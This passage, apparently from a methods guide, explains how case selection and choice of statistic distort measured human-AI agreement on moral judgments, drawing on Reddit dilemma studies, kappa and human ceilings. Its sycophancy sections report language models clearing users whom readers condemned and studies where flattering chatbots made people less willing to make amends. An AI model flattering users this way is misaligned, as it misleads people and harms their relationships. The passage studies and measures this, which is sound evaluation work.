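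Hendrycks and colleagues also selected cases for ETHICS through adversarial filtration, which removes test examples that a model can solve from superficial cues in the wording. This favours cases that are clear to people but hard for the kind of model that did the filtering, so it tends to lower measured agreement. Excluding ambiguous cases, as ETHICS also does, tends to raise it, so an evaluator who knows only about that exclusion could misjudge the bias.

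*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark outside ethics, shows how these rules combine. It consists of simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A question was kept only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. Even if every model answers a question correctly 97% of the time, there is a 46% chance of at least one wrong answer across all 20 tries (1 − 0.97²⁰). Questions that the models never get wrong are excluded, so the scores understate how well models do on simple questions in general.

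The final test set has 544 questions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on it, 16 of which came out after data collection had finished. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The filter didn't use the newer models' mistakes, but it can still affect these models unequally, because each may have inherited more or fewer weaknesses from the five older models.

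The researchers also filtered on human performance. They dropped ambiguous questions and those that fewer than three of four people had answered correctly, which reduced the candidate opening questions from 315 to 136 and raised individual people's accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%. The researchers used the same four answers per question to filter the set and to calculate the 90.8%, so a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower. Moral test sets that keep only cases with high agreement overstate human consensus for the same reason, unless a separate group of people provides the final labels.

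### Questions to ask of any test set

An evaluator can answer most of these questions from a paper's methods section and its published data.

1. How many candidate cases did the builders start with, and how many did they drop at each step? If votes exist for the dropped cases, compare their consensus levels with those of the cases that stayed.
2. Did human agreement help to decide which cases stayed? If so, check whether the builders collected new judgments for the labels or used the same votes twice.
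3. Did any model's answers help to decide? Find out which model it was, how many tries it had, and whether the system now being tested is a later version of it or comes from the same company.
4. What did the builders mean by "clear", "ambiguous" or "controversial"? They may have counted votes, applied a rule or relied on their own impression, and only votes show the consensus level.
5. Who wrote the cases and the answer options? Look especially for options written by a model, and for sets of options that are unusually far apart.
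6. What happened to ties, undecided judges, refusals and verdicts such as "everyone is at fault"? Dropping them usually removes some of the most contested cases.
7. Which two verdicts does the agreement rate compare? The AI's side may be a real reply, a choice from a list or another model's reading of a policy, and the human side may be one person or a majority.
8. How many cases are there in each stratum, and what is the agreement rate in each? If the paper gives only the total, the raw data may allow the evaluator to work out the rest.

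## Checking test sets built from online posts and viral cases

Many moral test sets consist of stories that people chose to post online, so part of the selection happened before any researcher saw the cases. The best-documented source is r/AmItheAsshole. Researchers have analysed hundreds of thousands of its posts, and we can use their figures to trace how cases are selected, from the original quarrel to the test set.

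### From a quarrel to a test case

Suppose a man promises to lend his brother a car for a job interview but changes his mind that morning, and the brother misses the interview. Most quarrels like this never reach the forum. The man would post about it only if he doubted that he behaved well or wanted strangers to reassure him that he did.

Posters' doubt filters out clear cases, since few people ask whether they were wrong to rob a friend or right to help one. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, studied 369,161 posts from the forum and thought it likely that they leave out egregious harm. Other people post because they want support and are fairly sure they did nothing wrong, so their posts add clear acquittals. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*, note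 that the forum's members have discussed how many posters want validation.

The forum seems to cover ordinary moral worries fairly well. Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, a sample designed to match the census, to describe a time they worried they had been in the wrong. The kinds of dilemma that were common on the forum were also common in this group (correlation 0.73). But both groups described only situations that had troubled them, so the comparison can't show how many clear cases are missing.

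Who posts also affects the balance of verdicts. Betti and colleagues collected 33,421 posts that gave the writer's age and gender. Their totals imply that readers condemned about 31% of the men's posts and 17% of the women's. The gap shrank when the researchers compared posts about similar situations. Among 63 pairs that annotators confirmed as similar, the gap was 3 percentage points, but the margin of error includes both no gap and a gap of 16 points. The researchers suggest that men post about more questionable conduct. If so, a test set made up mostly of men's posts would contain more condemnations even if readers treated men and women alike.

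The man then writes the only account that anyone will judge. If he leaves out his promise, readers may see a fairly clear wrong as a close case, or even side with him. His wording may matter too. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, cite earlier research in which people who described themselves in the passive voice (for example, "I was told to leave") more often received a favourable verdict. People who really were on the receiving end have more reason to write that way, so this doesn't prove that the wording swayed anyone. The AI and the readers judge the same one-sided text, so a high agreement rate shows only that they react alike to the man's story. They might still disagree if they heard from his brother.

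Readers reply with a verdict and vote other replies up or down. After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the verdict of the highest-scoring comment, which may not be the majority verdict. Suppose one comment clearing the man scores 900, and three comments blaming him score 400 each. The bot would label him not at fault. Betti and colleagues add up the scores on each side, so they would label him at fault, by 1,200 to 900. The consensus level is 0.57 by score but 0.75 by number of comments.

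Yudkin and colleagues found that weighting comments by their votes usually gives similar results to counting each comment equally (a correlation of 0.96). This is reassuring about both methods, but not about labels taken from a single top comment. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) warns that votes don't explicitly express a moral judgment and can depend on earlier votes. A comment may do well because it is funny or came early, and an early lead can make a close case look clear.

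The forum clears most of the people who post there. Nguyen and colleagues found that "not the asshole" made up 65% of official verdicts in 2018 and 55% in 2019, so the mix of verdicts in a test set depends partly on the year its posts were collected. People outside the forum partly agree with it. When Yudkin and colleagues had 1,227 online participants judge 5,090 of the posts, the correlation with the forum's verdicts was 0.59. Most posts had only three or four of these judges, which tends to lower the correlation, but the researchers had also picked equal numbers of acquitted, condemned and disputed posts, which tends to raise it. We therefore can't tell from this figure how often outsiders would overturn the forum's verdict on a typical post.

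The forum accepts only non-violent conflicts, so moderators could remove the post if the brothers had hit each other. Enforcing this rule removes some of the clearest wrongs, which lowers the share of condemnations, but the remaining stories are just as one-sided.

Finally, researchers apply their own filters. Nguyen and colleagues kept 108,307 of 148,691 posts, partly by requiring at least 10 comments. Yudkin and colleagues required at least five and kept 369,161 of 509,230. Posts that the forum condemned averaged 108 comments, compared with 79 for those it acquitted, so a minimum number of comments probably favours condemned posts. Selecting only the most discussed posts would favour them much more.

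Vote thresholds directly affect how close the cases in a test set are. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses 11,270 posts on which at least 70% of readers agreed, because the researchers wanted to study gender without interference from ambiguous cases. If readers split 60 to 40 over the man and his car, this threshold would exclude his case. Chen and colleagues deliberately added divisive posts, so they would have been more likely to include it.

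### Controversial, near the boundary or viral

Researchers who work with the forum use "controversial" to mean different things. Nguyen and colleagues use it when they discuss how many comments a post attracts. Yudkin and colleagues apply it to posts on which neither verdict reaches two-thirds of the weighted vote. Chen and colleagues define controversy as the share of verdicts on the minority side.

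It helps to keep three properties apart. A case is controversial if people argue loudly about it, near the boundary if people are split or unsure, and viral if a great many people saw it. Each can occur without the other two:

- A village church stops ringing its bells at night. Five residents fight the decision for months, while nearly everyone else in the village approves and nobody outside it hears of the matter. The case is controversial, but it isn't close or viral.
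- A woman gives away a present from a friend who will never find out. The few people she asks are evenly split on whether this was wrong, and none of them cares enough to argue. The case is near the boundary only.
- Fifty million people watch a video of a man kicking a puppy, and almost all of them condemn him. The case is viral, but there is little to argue about.

Loud argument about a case is weak evidence that its verdict is hard to predict. For example, the Supreme Court's June decisions were easier to forecast than its spring ones, even though they are often more controversial.

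A split vote also doesn't show whether individuals are unsure, since a near-even vote may reflect two confident groups or widespread doubt. Chen and colleagues used a language model to classify each comment as certain or uncertain. The majority usually sounded more certain when the minority was smaller than about 30%, but either side could sound more certain when the vote was close to even. Asking the same people again, as in the kidney experiments, would help show whether they are unsure.

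Research on what spreads online mostly concerns language. Brady and colleagues studied Twitter arguments about contentious topics and found that each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. If the effect compounds, three such words would raise them by 73% (1.2³ = 1.73). *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* links sharing to language about political opponents in posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* reports that posts with moral words are more likely to go viral, but that too much moral language reduces sharing. The same study found little moral language in people's private Facebook updates, so a collection of viral posts probably contains far more of it than ordinary conversation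 does.

These results don't show whether viral cases are close calls. One story may spread because it has an obvious villain and nearly everyone agrees about it, while another may split the country between two political camps that are each almost unanimous. The results do suggest that the version of a story that spreads will often be more loaded than a neutral account, which adds to the one-sidedness. To find out whether a viral case is contested, an evaluator has to collect verdicts on it, preferably from people who haven't seen the online reaction.

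### Sycophancy tests that use only condemned posts

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Several tests of it use only posts whose author the forum found at fault. The best-known of these tests, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 language models 2,000 such posts. On average, the models said the author was not at fault in 51% of cases, which the paper compares with a human figure of 0%.

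The human score is 0% because the researchers kept only posts that the forum had condemned. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain that they took the forum's verdict from the top comment. Other readers may well have disagreed with it. If a quarter of readers cleared each post's author, a randomly chosen reader would score 25%, and the gap between models and people would be 26 points instead of 51.

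The 51% is also hard to interpret without a comparison set of posts whose posters were judged not at fault. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would have cleared about 50% of the posters without any bias towards them, while one that blamed every poster would have had a perfect score of 0%.

Suppose a model agrees with 95% of the forum's acquittals and 60% of its condemnations. If 70% of cases are acquittals, its overall agreement rate is 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60%, or 84.5%. Both the 84.5% and the 60% are correct, but the first measures how often the model matches the forum's verdict across all cases, and the second measures how often it tells people they were wrong when the forum thinks they were.

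An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows how much the choice matters with real models. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 2,000 condemned posts and 2,000 acquitted ones. When it had to answer in one word, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 95% of the acquittals but only 48% of the condemnations. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 53% of the acquittals and 82% of the condemnations. Reweighting these rates gives the following results:

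| Share of posts the forum condemned | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | A rule that acquits everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80.9% | 61.7% | 70% |
| 50% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 50% |
| 100% | 48% | 82% | 0% |

The ranking of the two models reverses when about 55% of the posts are condemned. Gemini looks far better on a test set with only condemned posts. On a mix closer to the forum's own, it does worse than a rule that acquits everyone, because it blames so many people the forum cleared.

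On average, the eight models missed 44% of condemnations and 25% of acquittals, so they leaned towards the person asking. But only five of them made more mistakes on condemned posts, while Gemini and two others made more on acquitted ones. A test set without acquitted posts would have shown the five models' leniency but not the harshness of the other three.

A test set made up mostly of condemned posts can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. When Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct advice, even if critical, Meta's Llama 4 Scout agreed with 92% of the condemnations, up from 66%, but its agreement with acquittals fell from 62% to 23%. If 30% of posts were condemned, its overall agreement would have dropped from about 63% to 44%. The same request helped GPT-4o, which agreed with 59% of condemnations instead of 48% and still agreed with 90% of acquittals.

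A set of condemned posts is still a reasonable choice for an evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot reassures people who behaved badly. There is also evidence that such reassurance affects people. In one experiment for the 2026 paper, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic version, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. This result doesn't depend on the 0% baseline. However, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so the experiment compares steady approval with steady disapproval, not with balanced advice.

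Newer tests change who tells the story in order to separate flattery from leniency. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reuses posts whose authors the forum condemned for some measures, but for moral sycophancy it uses 1,000 pairs of stories. One story in each pair comes from someone the forum cleared, and the other presents the same conflict from the opponent's side. A model that clears the narrator both times is siding with whoever tells the story. The real opponents never posted, so their versions presumably rely on facts that the original author chose to report.

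*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a smaller change. A language model rewrites each post in the third person, keeping every material fact, and adds the question of whether "Person A" acted wrongly. If the tested model blames Person A but clears the same person when that person is the user, the verdict depends on who is asking. If it clears the person in both versions, it may be more lenient than the forum, which would be a moral disagreement rather than flattery.

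### Cases the models have already read

Agreement can also be too high because a model's training data included both the case and the verdict. Language models are trained on online text, which includes well-known dilemmas, published experiments and Reddit threads. Suppose a model agrees with people on 80% of new cases, but has memorised the verdicts for 30% of a test set and matches 98% of those. Its agreement on the whole set is then 85.4%. Memorisation raises agreement most on contested cases, because their verdicts are hardest to work out from the story. A set of famous dilemmas can therefore look easier than a set of equally contested new ones. For this reason, Russo and colleagues discarded posts that a model still recognised.

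A model trained on a verdict won't necessarily repeat it. Betti and colleagues note that developers use Reddit extensively as training data, yet the models in *Social Sycophancy* contradicted many of the forum's condemnations. Evaluators therefore have to test for the effect of familiarity rather than assume it.

Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between human and GPT-3.5 ratings of 464 published scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 of these scenarios, changing a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to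 four models.

The correlation between human and model ratings was at least 0.97 for every model on the original scenarios, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording a scenario moved people's average rating by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on the results of psychology experiments. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning.

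But rewording changed the cases as well as their familiarity. People's average rating moved closer to neutral in all 30 scenarios, and its average distance from neutral fell from 2.9 points to 1.1. People also disagreed with one another more in 28 of the 30. Agreement could therefore fall because the new cases were much less clear-cut, even if the models had never seen the originals. Some of the new scenarios are also very strange, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito.

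We can check how much closeness to neutral explains by counting positive ratings as "acceptable" and negative ones as "wrong". GPT-4o-mini agreed with the average human verdict on all 30 original scenarios. On the reworded ones, it agreed on 21 and disagreed on eight, and the average human rating of the remaining one was exactly neutral. In four of the eight disagreements, the human average was within half a point of neutral, so closeness could easily explain them. The other four were clearer disagreements. For example, people mildly approved of running on a marathon course in order to win, but GPT-4o-mini rated this −3.90, almost the same as its rating for taking a shortcut to win.

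Closeness therefore can't be the whole explanation. Memorized verdicts could explain the other mistakes, but so could a tendency to miss small changes in any text, familiar or not. All four models are based on systems from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may miss fewer of these changes.

A better test would vary familiarity and closeness separately. An evaluator could reword a famous case without changing its meaning, then check that a new group of people still gives it the same ratings. If the AI's agreement falls, its earlier score probably depended on the familiar wording. The evaluator could also change a clear case so that the opposite judgment is just as clear. For example, a person who finds a briefcase and looks for its owner could instead hide it from the owner. If the AI still approved, closeness couldn't explain its mistake.

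## Choosing a statistic for cases on which people disagree

Evaluators commonly use four statistics to measure agreement between humans and AI: raw agreement with the majority label, agreement relative to the human ceiling, Cohen's kappa, and the distance between human and AI distributions of verdicts. Each changes differently as the share of contested cases rises, and some of the change would occur even if the AI always gave the verdict that most people would give.

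### Noise in majority labels

On a contested case, the majority label from a few annotators often differs from the majority view in the population. If 55% of people think an act is wrong, the majority label from three random annotators matches the population's verdict only 57.5% of the time (0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45). An AI that always gave the population's verdict would score 57.5% on such cases, and no AI could do better on average without knowing which three people the evaluator had asked.

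On a closely divided case, adding annotators improves accuracy slowly. The majority of five annotators would match the population's verdict 59.3% of the time, and the majority of 101 would match it about 84% of the time. On a case with 95% consensus, three annotators are enough to reach 99.3%.

Noisy labels also hide differences between AI systems. Let $q$ be the chance that an AI gives the population's verdict and $m$ the chance that the label does. If the two are independent, the agreement rate is

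$$A = qm + (1-q)(1-m).$$

At 95% consensus, an AI that always gives the population's verdict scores 99.3%, and one that gives it 60% of the time scores 59.9%. At 55% consensus, the same two systems score 57.5% and 51.5%, so the gap between them falls from about 40 points to 6.

### Estimating the human ceiling

Whether a score of 57.5% is poor depends on how well people do on the same cases. The human ceiling is the agreement that one person, or a second group of people, reaches with the human labels used to score the AI. With a single panel, an evaluator can estimate it by comparing each annotator's verdict on each case with the majority verdict of the other annotators, then averaging the results. Alternatively, the evaluator can have a second panel judge the same cases and compare the two panels' majority labels.

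The next table gives the expected agreement with the majority label of three random people. It is $cm + (1-c)(1-m)$ for one more person, where $c$ is the consensus level in the population, and $m^2 + (1-m)^2$ for a second panel of three.

| Consensus level | AI that always gives the population's verdict | One more person | Second panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| 65% | 71.8% | 56.5% | 59.5% |
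| 75% | 84.4% | 67.2% | 73.6% |
| 85% | 93.9% | 80.7% | 88.6% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 94.3% | 98.6% |

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, since an AI can exceed it. Individual people sometimes hold the minority view, so a system that always sides with the majority will match the label more often than they do. Such a system is good at predicting majorities, but this doesn't make it a better moral judge.

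The human and the AI must be compared with the same kind of label, unlike the judges and models in the study by Machidon and colleagues. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge rated 168 images. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI scored 0.53 to 0.58 against each person, close to the average of 0.53 between pairs of people. It scored 0.73 against the majority label of the four, higher than any pair of people, but most of that lead arises because the majority label is less noisy than one person's rating.

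He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much of such a lead remains in a fair comparison, using data from software engineering rather than ethics. Six people rated how well 400 notes by programmers explained the reason for a change to some code. On the half of the notes that divided the raters most, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the median human rating, while the raters scored only 0.40 against one another. But a held-out rater scored 0.57 against the median of the other five, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

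### Why the ceiling needs strata

Human agreement depends on the mix of cases just as AI agreement does. Suppose an AI gives the population's verdict 90% of the time on both clear and contested cases. With three annotators per case, it scores 89.4% on clear cases (95% consensus) and 56.0% on contested ones (55% consensus). If 10% of the test set is contested, the AI scores 86.1% and a held-out person scores 90.0%. If half is contested, the AI scores 72.7% and the person 72.5%. The AI goes from four points below the person to slightly above solely because the selection of cases changed. Reporting clear and contested cases separately shows that the AI is 5 points below people on the clear cases and 5 points above them on the contested ones.

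Sorting the cases can also make the human ceiling misleading if the evaluator uses the same votes to sort the cases and to measure the ceiling. Suppose 95% of a population would give the same label to each case, and a case counts as contested if three annotators split two to one. Only one of the three pairs of annotators then agrees, so human agreement is 33% by construction. A fourth person from the same population would match the majority label on 90.5% of these cases (0.95² + 0.05²). The fourth person seems far more reliable than the original three only because the evaluator didn't select cases for that person's disagreement.

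He and colleagues found this effect in real ratings. On short summaries of code about which all three raters differed, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. The researchers then gave a human rater the AI's role and picked the contested summaries by the other two raters' disagreement. The human came out ahead by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way, led by only 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using one group of annotators to sort the cases and a separate group to supply the labels and the ceiling.

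The ceiling also depends on who is on the panel. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The AI's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, depending on the quality rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five online workers. Each worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. The experts predicted the workers' ratings as badly as the AI did. An evaluator who used a held-out worker's correlation with the other workers as the ceiling would conclude that the AI had failed, while one who used the experts' correlation with the workers would conclude that it had matched human performance. For moral cases, the ceiling should come from the population whose verdicts the evaluator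 wants to predict.

Even with the right people, the estimate of the human ceiling depends on the method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that an informal human ceiling changes substantially with the choice of estimator. It accepts a claim that a system reaches some percentage of the ceiling only if the claim holds at the cautious end of the range of estimates. Dividing by the ceiling is especially risky for contested moral cases. At 55% consensus, a held-out person does only 0.7 points better than a coin flip, so a small error in the estimate greatly changes how far above chance an AI seems to be, relative to people.

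He and colleagues handle this by weighting cases in a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for human-level agreement. A case counts for more when people agree with one another more closely than a random scorer would agree with them. The contested half of the programmers' notes received 17% of the weight. In a moral test set with yes-or-no verdicts and three annotators, every split case would receive no weight, because two of its three pairs of annotators disagree and a random scorer would disagree with the annotators no more often than that. The score is useful for ranking systems on fairly clear cases, but it can't show how an AI handles disputed ones.

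### Cohen's kappa and the balance of verdicts

Raw agreement can be high simply because one verdict is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often two raters would agree if each kept the same overall share of verdicts but assigned them at random. Let $h$ be the share of cases that people condemn and $a$ the share that the AI condemns. Chance agreement is then $E = ha + (1-h)(1-a)$, and

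$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}.$$

If people and the AI agree on 90% of cases and each condemns half, the agreement expected by chance, $E$, is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If they still agree on 90% but each condemns only 10%, $E$ rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

Correcting for chance can turn high raw agreement into a low score. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), failures by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell into the same category 95.1% of the time, but kappa was 0.29. About 96% of each company's failures were in one category, so chance alone would give 93.0% agreement. Kappa can also be negative when most ratings match. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of legal summaries agreed exactly 78.6% of the time, and kappa was −0.11.

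Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a rule that gives every case the same verdict gets no credit. If people condemn 30% of cases, a rule that acquits everyone agrees with them on 70%, but its kappa is 0, and it would still be 0 if they condemned a different share. However, comparing kappas from test sets with different selection rules can be misleading. Cases near the boundary tend to divide evenly between acceptable and wrong, so choosing them lowers chance agreement and can raise kappa with no change in the AI.

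Suppose people condemn 10% of all cases, and an AI gives the opposite of the human verdict in a random 10%. The AI condemns 18% of cases, agrees with people on 90%, and has a kappa of 0.59. On a test set of borderline cases, where people condemn half, it still agrees with them on 90%, but its kappa is 0.80. Even if agreement on that test set fell to 85%, kappa would be 0.70, still higher than the 0.59 for all cases.

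Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of cases that the two raters condemn. This estimate is highest when verdicts split evenly, so AC1 falls while kappa rises, from 0.87 to 0.80 in the example of the careless AI. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, found the same pattern in real data. Four language models checked 15,600 company filings for numerical limits attached to the company's debts, and each found one in about a fifth of the filings. Including attachments raised that share by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, bringing it closer to half. Disagreement between the models barely changed, but kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of models because of the chance terms alone.

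Neither kappa nor AC1 gives the true level of chance agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that the chance term follows from a model of how raters would assign labels without real agreement, so replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured and does not correct an error in kappa. The size of the correction also varies widely between test sets. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 points on one benchmark for AI judges, 23.7 on another and 10.2 on a third. Evaluators should therefore publish the four counts behind both statistics: how often the humans and the AI both condemn, how often both accept, and how often each condemns alone. Readers can then compute either coefficient and see whether the humans or the AI condemn more often.

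### Choosing a harder baseline than chance

Random guessing is often too low a baseline, as forecasts of the United States Supreme Court illustrate. Stiglitz reports that the model described earlier correctly predicted 74% of the justices' individual votes. Always predicting a vote to reverse would have been right 65% of the time, because the Court tends to take cases whose decisions it wants to overturn. The published results imply a kappa of about 0.42. For case outcomes, the model was right 82% of the time and always predicting reversal would have been right 73% of the time, a difference of about five cases out of 56.

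Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued and decided on its merits in the term that began in October 2025. They conclude that conventional metrics overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment, not analysis of the particular case, and the models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions. If a model predicts a 6–3 split along the usual lines and the Court rules unanimously for the side the six were expected to favour, the model gets the outcome and six of the nine votes right, even though it wrongly expected the justices to divide by ideology.

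The equivalent for moral judgments is a rule that uses only superficial information, such as the most common verdict for each topic. If such a rule matches people on 80% of a test set, an AI's score of 84% is much less impressive than it seems when compared with a coin flip. The evaluator should recompute this baseline for each stratum, since selection changes it too.

### Distance between distributions of verdicts

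All these statistics reduce human judgments to one verdict per case, or one per person. Russo and colleagues instead compared the AI's share of "acceptable" verdicts over many runs with the human share. If a proportion $c$ of people give the majority verdict and the AI gives it in a proportion $r$ of its answers, the distance is $|c - r|$.

Part of any decline in agreement on contested cases is built into this measure. An AI that always gives the majority verdict has $r = 1$, so its distance is $1 - c$. That distance rises ninefold, from 0.05 at 95% consensus to 0.45 at 55%.

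The distance also barely depends on which side an AI takes in a close dispute. At 55% consensus, always giving the minority verdict produces a distance of 0.55, only 0.10 worse than always giving the majority one. At 95% consensus, the same two strategies produce distances of 0.95 and 0.05. A coin flip has a distance of only 0.05 on the contested case, but 0.45 on the clear one. An evaluator who selected only close cases would therefore rank the coin above an AI that always sided with the majority.

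A difference of zero between the human and AI shares isn't a realistic target. If 32 people and 32 runs of an AI draw their verdicts from the same evenly divided distribution, their shares will still differ by about 0.10 on average because the samples are small. At 95% consensus, the average difference is about 0.04. A second human panel of the same size would differ from the first by the same amount on average, so these distances serve as the human ceiling for this statistic.

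### A spread of opinion or one answer

An AI scores better on distributional distance when it reproduces human disagreement, and whether it should is disputed. Russo and colleagues argue that people who want advice on a moral dilemma benefit from hearing several views, and that they probably need advice most when others disagree. Another concern is that if millions of people consult a system that always takes the side favoured by 55%, its advice to all of them omits the view held by the other 45%.

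One argument for giving a single answer is consistency. If the public were split 55 to 45 on removing a post, a moderator who removed 55% of identical posts would match public opinion but treat the people who wrote them unfairly. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, assumes that a settled judgment should survive rewording, so an AI that says "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should say "no" when asked whether it opposes it. Many models fail this test. Across twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million trials, all 23 configurations of ten models showed some bias towards a word, a position on the page, a label or an affirmative verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the difference between the two forms of the question was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

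Such biases can look like pluralism. An AI that answers "no" to every question condemns an action when asked whether it approves and accepts the action when asked whether it opposes. If the evaluator uses both forms equally often, half of the AI's verdicts will be "acceptable", which nearly matches a public split 55 to 45. Huang suggests letting the AI state its decision in its own words and having another model record it. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. Rewording affects the other statistics too, so evaluators should use several equivalent forms of each question whichever statistic they report.

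The choice of statistic depends on what the AI is for. A system that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce the spread of human answers, so distributional distance suits it. One that decides complaints should treat identical cases alike, so agreement with the majority label is the better measure. An adviser can tell each user that people are divided and why, which neither statistic measures. Varying the verdict between users doesn't tell them this, since each user sees only one answer.

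### Drawing agreement against consensus

For most purposes, the most informative result is a curve of agreement rate against consensus level, from 0.5 to 1, with the human ceiling as a second line. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommended reporting agreement separately by level of human consensus, and He and colleagues later added the held-out human. They also ranked the items by disagreement and recalculated the gap in overlapping groups of 100 or 120, to check that their results didn't depend on where they cut the strata. People were clearly ahead where human consensus was high. Their lead shrank towards zero on the most disputed items, and the AI moved ahead on some criteria.

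If an AI falls below the human line where consensus is high, it is making mistakes that few people would make. Where consensus is low, the labels may be too noisy to reveal much. With three annotators per case and 55% consensus, an AI that always gives the population's verdict would match the majority label 57.5% of the time on average, and one that always gives the opposite would match it 42.5% of the time. Every system's expected agreement therefore lies within a 15-point band. With 101 annotators, the band runs from about 16% to 84%, so extra annotators are most useful on contested cases.

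Votes from three annotators are also a poor guide to where a case belongs on the horizontal axis. Suppose 90% of cases have a true consensus of 95% and the rest have 55%. Three annotators will split on 14% of the clear cases and 74% of the contested ones. Because clear cases are more common, they make up 63% of the cases with a split vote. A curve built from these votes would present the AI's agreement on mostly clear cases as its agreement on contested ones.

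The curve is easier to interpret with error bars and with separate lines for cases that people mostly condemn and cases they mostly accept. Error bars show where cases are sparse. With 100 cases at a given consensus level and agreement near 50%, the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. Separate lines reveal leniency that an average can hide. For example, GPT-4o agreed with 95% of the forum's acquittals but 48% of its condemnations.

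A selection rule that depends only on the consensus level changes how many cases lie at each point of the curve, and so the width of the error bars, but on average it doesn't move the curve. A rule that also depends on something else may move the whole curve, for example if an evaluator keeps only the cases an earlier model got wrong, or only lies told for a good cause. Adding more annotators won't correct that shift.

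## Deciding which cases should count and drawing a sample

An evaluator who builds a new test set can choose the selection rule instead of reconstructing someone else's. They have to decide which population of cases the agreement rate should describe, find cases from it, measure how closely contested each one is, and draw a random sample, all before looking at the AI's verdicts.

### What the agreement rate should describe

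The target population depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. If the claim is about a chatbot's advice, the population is the moral questions users ask. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as paying invoices or answering email, also faces moral situations in which nobody asks it anything, so a claim about the agent requires sampling those situations too. The evaluator can also weight each case by the harm a wrong verdict would do.

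This choice can change the score a lot. The first model in the earlier example (97% agreement on clear cases, 60% on contested ones) scores 93.3% when 10% of users' questions are contested. If a wrong verdict does five times as much harm on a clear case as on a contested one, clear cases carry 98% of the weight and the model scores 96.2%. If a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm on a contested case, the two groups carry equal weight and the model scores 78.5%.

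### Whether contested cases deserve the most weight

Many researchers would give contested cases extra weight because advice seems most useful there. As Russo and colleagues point out, most people already know they were wrong to steal candy from a toddler. On this view, a chatbot that matches people only on obvious cases tells them little they didn't know.

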